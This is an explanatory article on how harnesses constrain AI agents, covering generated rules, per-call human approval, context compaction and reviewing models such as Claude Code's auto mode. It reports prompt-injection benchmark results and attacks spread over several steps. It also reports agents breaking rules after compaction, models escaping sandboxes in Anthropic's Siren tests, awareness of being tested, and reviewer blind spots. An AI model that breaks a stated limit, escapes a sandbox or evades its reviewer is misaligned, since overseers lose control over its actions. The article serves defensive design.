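The trigger is an event, here a proposed deletion. The check runs a small test written by a developer. Enforcement can mean asking the user, making the model re-examine its plan, carrying out a different action, or stopping the agent. When the rule calls for asking the user or re-examining the plan, binding happens only when the call comes up.

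People can write AgentSpec rules by hand and reuse them for many tasks, or have a model generate them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun tried both on agents that run code, control simulated household robots, or drive simulated cars. For the generated rules, they used OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024.

| Agents | Handwritten rules | Rules generated by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Stopped over 90% of unsafe runs | Identified 87.26% of the risky code |
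| Household robots | Eliminated all hazardous actions | Recall 70.96%, precision 95.56% |
| Cars | Prevented every violation of traffic law | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

Precision is the share of a rule set's alarms that are justified, and recall is the share of real hazards the rule set catches. In their survey of agent products, Wang and colleagues interpret the 70.96% recall to mean that nearly 30% of the necessary constraints were missing. The figure is for one older model and household tasks, so it is weak evidence of what a current model would miss when writing rules for a code repository.

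AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies. If no rule covers server deletions, the agent will delete the branches without asking, each time the situation arises. Progent and Conseca block whatever the rules don't allow, so a missing rule only stops legitimate work. The dangerous mistake with these two systems is an allow rule that is too broad, such as one that permits deletions without restricting them to local branches.

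Rules about combinations of tool calls are easy to leave out because each call looks harmless by itself. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested fixed rules on 20 scenarios, including some in which one tool read sensitive data and another then contacted the network. The complete rule set classified all 20 correctly. Removing the rules about combinations and about tools that act contrary to their descriptions substantially reduced its accuracy.

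### Tests on newer models

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) generates most of its rules before any task arrives. A model drafts them from tool specifications, sample tasks and earlier failures. A solver then searches for any combination of facts in which the draft would violate a stated safety property, and an administrator reviews the result. The rules have three layers. Only the first, the minimum set of tools and resources, depends on the user's request. The second contains general prohibitions, and the third lists conditions that some calls must meet first, for example when the origin of an argument is uncertain.

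During the task, a model fills in a fixed form about each proposed call, including where its arguments came from. Code then applies the rules to the form. The solver's guarantee covers the rules but not the form's entries, so a wrong entry can still lead to a wrong verdict.

Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose 60 tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The table shows their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro. "Tasks" is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

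| Defense | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The undefended agent was already fairly resistant, so the defenses had less to prevent than in Progent's own test with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, ActGov prevented attacks that had succeeded 6.1% of the time without a defense, but it lowered task completion by 12.3 percentage points. Progent lowered it by only 6.2 points, but this was the model it performed best with. With MiniMax-M2.5, task completion under Progent fell from 85.7% to 51.0%.

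On AgentDyn, the designs that make most decisions at the start did badly. Progent completed between 3.3% and 21.7% of the tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed none with any of the four models. The setup may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues used their own adaptation of CaMeL, and they describe their version of Progent as working from predefined privileges, so it may not have gained permissions during the tasks. CaMeL's perfect security score means little, because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to exploit.

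ActGov had an advantage in this comparison because GPT-5.5 refined its rules over ten rounds on half of each benchmark, with human review, before the test on the other half. The two halves contained different pairs of a task and an attack, but the same task could occur in both. With the rules developed for AgentDojo, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the tasks. With the rules developed for AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of the tasks on AgentDojo. ActGov therefore suits an organization whose agents do similar work every day much better than one whose requests are hard to predict.

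Li and colleagues ran ToolFence and CaMeL on four benchmarks. The next table gives their results with Qwen3-max. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the attack success rate.

| Benchmark and attack | No defense | ToolFence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: text planted in tool results | 66.3% / 21.2% | 64.3% / 0.0% | 43.1% / 0.0% |
| ASB: planted text and false memories | 71.5% / 40.2% | 67.2% / 4.2% | 45.3% / 10.4% |
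| MCPTox: hostile tool descriptions | 67.2% / 38.1% | 65.4% / 6.1% | 44.4% / 12.3% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 62.4% / 76.3% | 61.1% / 29.4% | 40.1% / 35.2% |

On a subset of AgentDojo, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes its reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest. That description is hard to reconcile with a loss of 23 points on AgentDojo, and the loss was larger in the ActGov test.

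### Does the error move to the moment of writing?

The main argument for generated rules is that the model makes its mistakes when it writes the rules, rather than when it judges each call. A person can then read the rules before the agent acts, and the same call always gets the same verdict. If a reviewing model misses a dangerous call 5% of the time, independently at each attempt, an agent that proposes the call 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting it through at least once. A correct rule blocks the call every time, though the agent may still find a different call that the rule doesn't cover.

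ToolFence's experiments allow a direct comparison. Li and colleagues removed parts of the system, and also replaced it with a model that judged every call, on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B:

| Arrangement | Attacks succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
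| ToolFence without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |
| ToolFence without checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |

Compared with judging every call, writing the rules in advance halved the running time but reduced successful attacks by only 1.9 points. On this evidence, the time saved is a stronger reason to use generated rules than the gain in security. The checks on arguments accounted for much of the protection.

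Some mistakes can still happen at the moment of the call. ActGov needs a model to fill in its form each time, and ToolFence needs one whenever a rule is missing. ToolFence's model judges a proposal that planted text may have influenced, and Li and colleagues attribute part of the AgentLAB failures to this step. The attacker spreads instructions over several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the job, and the model may then grant too broad a permission. ToolFence would avoid this mistake if it never added permissions, but the fourth row of the table shows how many tasks would then fail.

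Even if each call is judged correctly, the calls may together cause harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an agent under an attacker's influence could anticipate Conseca's rules and reach a forbidden goal through a series of permitted actions. It also objects that Conseca's security depends on assuming the rule writer is safe. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the first problem and suggest rules about sequences, for example that the agent may reply only if the sender asked for a response. They consider such rules difficult because there are so many possible sequences.

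### Requests too vague for a rule

The original request, "clean up old branches", gives no age or location, so a model that writes rules for it has to guess. If the rules wrongly allow only local deletions, the agent reports a refusal and the user can correct the mistake. If they wrongly allow deletions on the server too, every deletion passes the check. Wang and colleagues argue that a better model can't solve this, because only the user knows the missing information.

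A request can also let other people influence what the rules should permit. When a user tells the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, anyone who can send such an email has that influence, which is why Conseca allowed the forwarding in that case. ToolFence failed in a similar way in a test of its permission checks, where it admitted 5 of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from one task in which the request itself gave the attacker's account as that of the user's new landlord. Li and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of checking where a value came from.

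Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest showing the user the rules and the reasons for them before the task starts, and asking the user for any information the rule writer lacks. Shi and colleagues also let a person review the initial rules, but they warn that an ambiguous request or a careless approval can still produce permissions that are too broad. In the branch example, the most useful question is whether the user also wants to delete the branches on the server. The harness can ask this once, before the model writes any rules, and the answer covers every deletion in the task.

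## Approval of each call by a person

Asking a person before the task starts can settle whether the agent may delete branches on the server at all, but not whether fix-login still contains work that somebody needs, because the agent hasn't listed the branches yet. The harness can wait to ask about such cases until the agent proposes the deletion, so the outcome depends heavily on how much attention the person gives the question.

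### How a run pauses and resumes

LangGraph, from the company LangChain, and the OpenAI Agents SDK are libraries for building agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tool servers. All three support approvals, and the old branches would go through roughly the same steps in each:

1. The model proposes to delete the branch fix-login on the server.
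2. The software recognizes that this call needs approval and pauses instead of executing it.
3. It saves enough of the run's state to continue later, possibly in another process.
4. The application shows a person the tool's name and arguments.
5. The person answers, and the run resumes with that answer.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer marks the deletion tool as needing approval. The program around the agent could then look like this, where `ask_user` stands for whatever displays the question:

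```python
result = await Runner.run(agent, "Clean up old branches.")
while result.interruptions:
    state = result.to_state()
    for item in result.interruptions:
        if ask_user(item.name, item.arguments):
            state.approve(item)
        else:
            state.reject(item)
    result = await Runner.run(agent, state)
```

The same loop handles approval requests from nested agents. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that a nested agent's call also pauses the outer run, so the same person reviews a subagent's deletion. If the program answers only some of the requests, those calls go ahead or fail, and the rest pause the run again.

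A plain yes or no is often too crude. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* offers four answers, and the developer chooses which of them each tool accepts:

| Answer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Approve | The call runs as the model proposed it |
| Edit | The call runs with arguments that the person has changed |
| Reject | The call doesn't run, and the model receives the refusal with the person's comment |
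| Respond | The call doesn't run, and the model receives the person's text as the tool's result |

"Respond" is meant for tools that put a question to the user. If a reviewer uses it to refuse the deletion of a branch, the model treats the text as a successful result and may report that the branch is gone. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because after a large change the model may change its approach and run the tool again.

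In MCP, either the harness or the tool server can ask the user for approval. The harness can ask before it sends a call to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends this for sensitive operations, along with showing the arguments so that the user can spot data that is about to be sent to the server. It leaves the design of the dialog to each application.

The server can also ask the user for approval after it receives the call. Under the July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, it ends the request by replying that it needs more input. The harness then asks the user and resends the whole call with the answer. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also lets the server attach a string containing its notes on the request. The harness must return this string unchanged, so any copy of the server can finish the job without having received the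 first request.

Resuming after a pause can cause failures even when the reviewer judged the call correctly. According to LangChain, LangGraph restarts the whole step instead of continuing from the line where it paused, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code posts a message to the team, the team gets it twice. Developers can avoid this by putting such actions after the pause or in a separate step.

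A more dangerous failure can occur when a developer sets LangChain's software to request approval for only some calls, such as deletions of branches changed in the last 30 days. The software checks this condition again when it resumes after the reviewer's answer. If it requests approval 29 days after the last change and the reviewer refuses two days later, the condition no longer holds, so the software treats the call as needing no review, ignores the refusal and deletes the branch. LangChain therefore requires conditions to give the same result every time for the same call, which rules out any that depend on the current time.

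### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for a person's response. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* lists typical waits of minutes for a question from an MCP server and months or years for an approval in a stored workflow. A call does no harm while it waits, but the job makes no progress. Somebody who starts an agent in the evening may find in the morning that it stopped at the first question.

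A harness can instead set a deadline, but it then needs a rule for what to do if nobody responds in time. OpenAI's advice for agents in authorized security testing is to refuse the call if the review times out or becomes unavailable. Treating no response as consent would make the approval step useless when nobody is watching. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) distinguishes a user who declines from one who closes the dialog without choosing. Neither has agreed, but the server may ask the second user again later.

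Claude Code has a similar rule for auto mode. When the reviewing model blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally asks the user. Anthropic explains that in an unattended run, Claude Code ends the process because there is no user to ask.

Long waits also make the saved state riskier to use. By the time someone answers, the developers may have changed the model, its instructions or the meaning of a tool's argument. OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean edition of the SDK's approval guide, advises storing a version marker with the state so that the run resumes under matching code, and keeping secrets out of the application data stored there. The state also contains the approvals, so it should be stored where the agent can't write.

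### What an approval should cover

A person who approves a call is answering one question, and software has to decide which later calls that answer applies to. *Approval Laundering* (Yang Wang, 2026) proposes a signed approval with seven fields: the person who gave it, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the permitted scope and an expiry. Omitting a field has a predictable effect on the branches.

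| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Person | A colleague's approval counts as the repository owner's |
| Session | An approval from last week's cleanup covers today's |
| Agent | A subagent uses an approval that the user gave to the main agent |
| Tool | An approval for listing branches also covers deleting them |
| Arguments | The user approves deleting test-2, and the agent deletes fix-login |
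| Expiry | The agent uses an approval months after the user has forgotten it |

The seventh field, scope, matters when an approval covers a pattern of calls and not a single one.

MCP's rules for the returned string show how software can check most of this. The string passes through the harness, so the server has to assume that somebody may have altered it. If it affects what the server permits, the server must protect it cryptographically. In simplified form:

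m = (person, expiry, H(tool, arguments))

string = (m, MACₖ(m))

The hash function H computes a short fingerprint of the call. MACₖ(m) is a code that only someone with the server's secret key k can compute. When the call comes back, the server recomputes both, checks the time and compares the person with the current login. If the first call named test-2 and the second names fix-login, the fingerprints differ and the server refuses the second call.

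These checks still allow an approval to be used twice before it expires. If the first use deletes a branch and a colleague then creates a new one under the same name, the second use would delete the new branch. Model Context Protocol notes that the server has to enforce single use separately, which requires a record of the approvals it has already accepted.

The string also does not prove that a person answered. The answer reaches the server through the harness, so the server has to trust that the harness asked the user. For sensitive matters such as payments, MCP has a mode in which the harness only opens a web page, where the user deals with the server directly.

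The OpenAI Agents SDK ties an ordinary approval to the identifier of one proposed call. A second call needs a new approval even if its arguments are identical. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends including the arguments, and ideally the user, in the data the server signs, and refusing the action if the approval is invalid or stale.

EU law applies this principle to online payments by requiring "dynamic linking". Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of a regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018), the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that confirms the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, so banks may use one-time passwords, digital signatures or something comparable.

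The regulation also lets one code confirm a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total and to the payees. Somebody asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) how this should work when one file may hold thousands of account numbers. A request from an agent to delete 60 branches raises the same difficulty. A fingerprint of the whole list is easy to compute, but few people will read 60 names before approving the deletion.

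Two fields describe most of what matters about a payment, so dynamic linking also works well for a narrow tool that takes a branch name and a location. It helps less with a general shell, where the text of a command may not reveal its effects.

### Between the answer and the action

Suppose a user approves deleting the branch fix-login at five in the afternoon, while the agent is busy with something else. In the evening a colleague pushes two days of work to the branch, and at nine the next morning the agent deletes it. The person, tool and arguments all match the approval, which hasn't expired, but the user agreed to delete a branch without that work in it.

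Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition, but something changes before the program acts on the result. In operating systems the gap often lasts a tiny fraction of a second. Waiting for a person's approval can stretch it to hours or weeks, so ordinary changes by colleagues can cause trouble even without an attacker.

LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels or policies after a long pause, just before the action that depends on them. As with flags, the program should also check the permission again if it can change during the pause. If withdrawing permission must take effect immediately, the system that carries out the action should do the check, because any earlier check leaves time for the permission to be withdrawn before the action.

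For the branches, the harness can record which commit, or saved version, fix-login pointed to when the user saw the question. It can then ask the server to delete the branch only if it still points there, which the version-control program Git supports. The server compares and deletes in one operation, so the colleague's push makes the deletion fail and the agent has to ask again.

In September 2026, Wang reported measurements in which the actions that a coding harness executed sometimes went beyond what the user had approved.

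### How people answer

Per-call approval relies on each answer reflecting a decision. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 put the figure at 97%. It concluded that many users were approving by reflex. According to Wang and colleagues, this happens because a single request, such as restructuring a login module, can trigger dozens of questions, each interrupting the developer's work.

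The approval rate alone can't establish that users are careless. Let q be the share of prompts that concern a dangerous call, m the user's miss rate and f the user's false-block rate. Then

approval rate = q·m + (1 − q)(1 − f)

A high approval rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, a user who catches all of them and refuses 2% of the harmless calls approves about 97% of prompts, and so does a user who misses every dangerous call and refuses 3% of the harmless ones. The reviewing model in Codex approves about 99% of requests, according to Trębacz and colleagues, and nobody would call that approval fatigue. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a planted dangerous command.

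Anthropic's comparison of plans with single permissions is more suggestive. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, and 3% of single permission requests. The same people evidently do read some requests. But a plan gives them more to object to than a command does. They may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or does too much at once, so the 36-point difference doesn't measure lost vigilance.

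*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. At the time, Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often. They did so in around 9% of turns (the work between two user messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

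The two trends are consistent if experienced users stop checking each step and watch the work as a whole, stepping in when it goes wrong. Some of the difference may also come from who stays, since people who reach 750 sessions probably trusted the agent more than those who gave up after 20.

Watching an agent suits long, reversible work. A user who sees it rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes half a second. Someone also has to keep watching, and between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so most turns required much less supervision.

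### Standing approvals

Most approval dialogs let the user skip later ones. In Strands Agents, another library for building agents, a user can answer "trust", which approves the current call and every later call to the same tool in that session. The OpenAI Agents SDK can extend an approval to all further calls of a tool for the rest of the run. It saves this decision with the state, so it survives a pause and a restart. In Claude Code, "don't ask again" can outlast the session because an allow rule stays in a settings file.

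A standing approval is configuration that somebody writes in the middle of a task. An administrator who adds an allow rule presumably thinks about which calls it should cover, but a developer who clicks "don't ask again" has seen one call, wants to get on with the work, and decides about hundreds of future calls. The click moves those calls into the baseline, where they run without further approval. It doesn't extend the agent's envelope, since the developer could have approved each of them anyway.

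Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Anthropic considers the interpreter rules practically equivalent to allowing every command, because interpreters can run arbitrary code.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one. In the second, about 24% of active users had written one that broad. Either way, a large group had kept the approval prompts but removed most of their effect. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

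By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched to bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same pattern inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command that begins with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex without restrictions. These users worked at an AI company, so they more likely allowed such commands because the prompts had become an obstacle to their work than because they didn't know the risks.

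Wang and colleagues found that few products later narrow an agent's scope, so standing approvals accumulate. Having them expire at the end of the run or session would help. The user would need a few extra clicks the next day, but would decide again with the current task in mind. A harness can also offer a narrower default, such as "don't ask again about deleting local branches that are already merged", instead of approval for the whole tool.

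### The same decision on Android

Android permissions are an earlier example of one decision made at two binding times. Until 2015, Android listed an app's permissions, such as access to contacts or location, before installation. The user had to accept the whole list or do without the app, before having any experience of what the app did with the data.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether permission warnings shown at installation worked. They surveyed 308 Android users online, and they interviewed another 25 in a laboratory and watched them install apps. In both studies, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow. A minority noticed the warnings and understood them reasonably well, but most people made no real decision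 about whether to grant the permissions.

Asking the user at every use would not have been practical. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that recorded each time an app used a protected resource. In a week they collected 27 million records, more than 100,000 per phone per day. About three quarters of the requests came while the app was not visible to the user. The researchers then showed participants examples from their own phones. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and overall participants wanted to block more than a third.

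Android 6.0, released in 2015, took a middle course. An app asks when it first needs a sensitive permission, and the answer holds until the user changes it in the settings. In the terms used for agents, a grant is a standing approval based on the first use. Someone who grants an app access to their location while looking at a map may not want it to read their location at night.

Wijesekera and colleagues examined this weakness in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017). For several weeks, 131 people used phones that occasionally prompted them to say whether they would allow a request an app had just made. Their answers depended on the circumstances as well as on the app and the kind of data. The researchers then trained a classifier on past decisions and behavior, which would ask the user only when its prediction was uncertain. It predicted users' decisions correctly 96.8%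 of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as asking only on first use.

The parallel with agents is close for attention and standing approvals but weaker for the classifier. Android has a fixed list of permissions, so the classifier could learn from many similar cases, while a shell command may be unlike anything the user has seen. The study also measured agreement with what users said they wanted, which can differ from what is safe when, for example, the action is a deletion on a shared server.

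### Fewer questions, plans and clearer displays

One remedy is to ask less often, so that each question is unusual enough to get attention. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode, but with a model reviewing them, only three led to a question. Interfaces can also avoid a separate question. With the powerbox, for example, the user grants access to a file by choosing it.

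Setting conditions on a call's arguments is a simpler way to achieve the same result. With LangChain's software, a developer could let local deletions run and pause for approval only before those on the server. This works for a tool that takes the location as an argument, but not reliably for shell commands.

When users approve a plan instead of each call, they decide earlier and only once about the whole job. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with this kind of question. "Delete the 14 merged branches on your machine and leave the server alone" is easier to judge than 14 separate commands. But a plan in ordinary prose, like any instruction to the model, does not constrain anything by itself. The harness has to translate the approved plan into rules like Progent's or a fixed program like CaMeL's, and ask the user again when a call falls outside them.

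A clearer display helps with the questions that remain. By default, LangChain shows "Tool execution requires approval" followed by the call, but a developer can supply a function that writes a better description. MCP4H, a small open-source project, is based on the observation that an edit's arguments often don't reveal what it means. A reviewer who sees that one line will replace another may need the surrounding code to judge the change. The project's file server therefore produces a side-by-side comparison of the old and new versions, which it sends only to the reviewer so that it doesn't distract the model.

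For fix-login, a useful question would include the fact that the branch is on the shared server, who last changed it and when, and how many of its commits exist nowhere else. The harness can get these facts from the version-control program. It shouldn't get them from the acting model, which may have made the call because it was wrong about the branch. Descriptions from a tool server need similar caution. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients are supposed to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server.

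## Leaving the decision to a model

A model can approve or reject proposed calls in place of a person, so that nobody has to interrupt their work. Developers can write the constraint into the acting model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, but then the constraint never binds. They can also have a separate model review proposed calls while the harness enforces its verdicts. The constraint then binds at the last possible moment, when the verdict arrives.

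### A sentence in the instructions

A language model produces each reply from its context, the text that the harness sends with every request. The context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's messages, and earlier tool calls with their results. An instruction like "Leave the server alone" is a few words in that text, and it works only if it influences the model enough when it writes its next call.

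In short tasks, clearly stating the permitted scope works very well. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 cleanup and restart tasks to three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The original requests left some limits unstated, and the agents made changes outside the permitted scope in 13, 54 and 24 tasks respectively. The researchers then added a statement to each request that named, for example, the permitted owner and environment. In 384 new runs, none of the agents proposed a call outside that scope.

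Long tasks make it harder for a model to keep to a rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites work by Gamage in which models broke prohibitions more often as a conversation grew, even though the prohibition was still in the text. The proposed explanation is dilution, in which the rule competes with more and more other text for the model's attention. Chen saw no such effect in one model with a context of 5,900 tokens (words or parts of words), but an agent's context can grow far beyond that.

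### Rules lost in a summary

When the context approaches its limit, most harnesses replace the older part of the conversation with a short summary, usually written by a model. Developers call this compaction. Suppose the user says, "Clean up old branches, but leave the server alone," and the harness later summarizes the conversation as "The user wants old branches removed; 14 local ones are done." The agent can no longer see the instruction about the server, so when it finds more old branches there, it deletes them.

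*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment much like this. An agent had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not act until the user approved. It deleted nothing before compaction at 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30% of sessions.

Chen measured the same effect in seven models. Each scenario set a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule while the full text was in its context. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of cases, and two of them did so in 59%. Three judge models checked whether 81 of the summaries kept the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 cases where the summary kept it, but did so in 40% of the 63 cases where the summary lost it.

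Chen's other comparisons help explain when this happens:

- Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organization, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database. The models tend to refuse the second kind of request anyway.
- The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, three different agents broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time. With summaries by DeepSeek or Claude models, the figures ran from 33% to 93%.
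- A tighter limit on the summary's length made things worse. Cutting it from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%.

Shortening the text does no harm by itself. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents acted unsafely in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the constraints and in none when it kept them. The researchers had picked four areas of work where failures were common, so 87% is not a typical rate.

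*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 recorded coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept about 81% of them. They lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the statements about what the agent should leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the code it has already written, but an instruction such as "leave the server alone" leaves no trace in any file. Summaries did worse on ConPACT, a suite of compaction tests, where they kept only 17% of user constraints, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

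The remedy is to keep the rule out of the text that the harness summarizes. Chen's version, called pinning, reinserts the rule after every compaction. It took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Many harnesses already protect the system message from summarization. When Chen put the rule there, compaction caused no additional violations, whereas violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message. An administrator can protect a rule by placing it in the system message, but a user who types one mid-session depends on the summary to preserve it. Pinning keeps the rule in the model's context but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

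### When the task outweighs the rule

An agent may also break a limit it can see, to reach something that would help it finish the job. Anthropic tests for this in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that the company found fewer escapes with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026.

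*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's evaluation of whether models leave their sandboxes. A model receives a routine task, and something that would help with it lies outside the sandbox. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 faulty sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, in which the bait can be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may add pressure, such as urgency, but it neither tells the model to leave the sandbox nor permits it.

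Siren separately counts attempts to reach outside, use of what is there, and use without reasonable authorization. The last is the most serious, and its rate fell from 25.8% for an earlier model, Mythos 5, to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newer models still reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they were much more restrained in what they did there. 杨 reports that Anthropic hasn't fully established why this changed.

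A written rule helped here too. When a few sentences in the system message described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. For the newest models, about 2% or less remained.

The low rates may also make the models look better than they are, because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's behavioral audits, Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. Those audits are separate from the sandbox tests, and nobody has published how much the awareness changes the model's behavior.

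A model can also follow its instructions while relying on a false statement in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the real internet. A working network limit would have blocked this access whatever the models believed about their surroundings.

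### How auto mode reviews a call

Auto mode in Claude Code uses the second arrangement. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283. In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, a proposed call goes through up to four steps:

1. The permission rules and a built-in list of safe tools come first. Reading files and searching code can't change anything, so these calls run without review.
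2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review. They are frequent, and the user can inspect or undo them through version control.
3. Other calls go to the reviewing model. They include shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, new subagents and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The model first answers with a single word, block or allow, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
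4. If the first answer is "block", the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before it decides. Only this second verdict can stop the call.

The reviewing model works from a text that is fixed except for three parts users can change: a description of the infrastructure they trust, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. More than twenty default rules block actions such as destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing review on shared systems.

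Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The request "Clean up old branches" doesn't mention the server, so the reviewer should block a mass deletion there. The reviewer should also consider what a command does, not only how it is worded. If the agent wrote tidy.sh earlier in the session and now proposes to run it, the reviewer should judge the script's contents, which are in the record of the agent's tool calls.

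The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the comments because the agent might argue for its action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes the tool results because planted instructions usually enter through them. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions users had plainly requested.

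If the user never named a particular job and the agent cancels "job abc123", a reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. Similarly, if a colleague wrote tidy.sh last month, its contents would appear only in a tool result, so the reviewer would presumably see just the script's name.

Two further checks partly compensate for this. A separate detector scans tool results and adds a warning to the acting model's context if a result looks like an attempt to redirect the model. The reviewing model also checks each task an agent hands to a subagent, because inside the subagent that task looks like a request from the user. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines all its actions and, if necessary, adds a warning to its report.

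When a call is blocked, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the decision goes back to the user.

### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex uses a reviewing model more narrowly. Its sandbox already limits file and network access, and OpenAI describes auto-review as changing the reviewer without changing those limits. The model reviews requests to run a command or edit a file outside the sandbox or to open a blocked network connection, along with some calls to outside tools and visits to new websites. It does not review ordinary work inside the sandbox.

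| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Calls under review | Most calls except reads and edits in the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some others that need approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages and tool calls | A shortened transcript that includes the agent's visible comments and tool results |
| Own investigation | None in the March 2026 design | Can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
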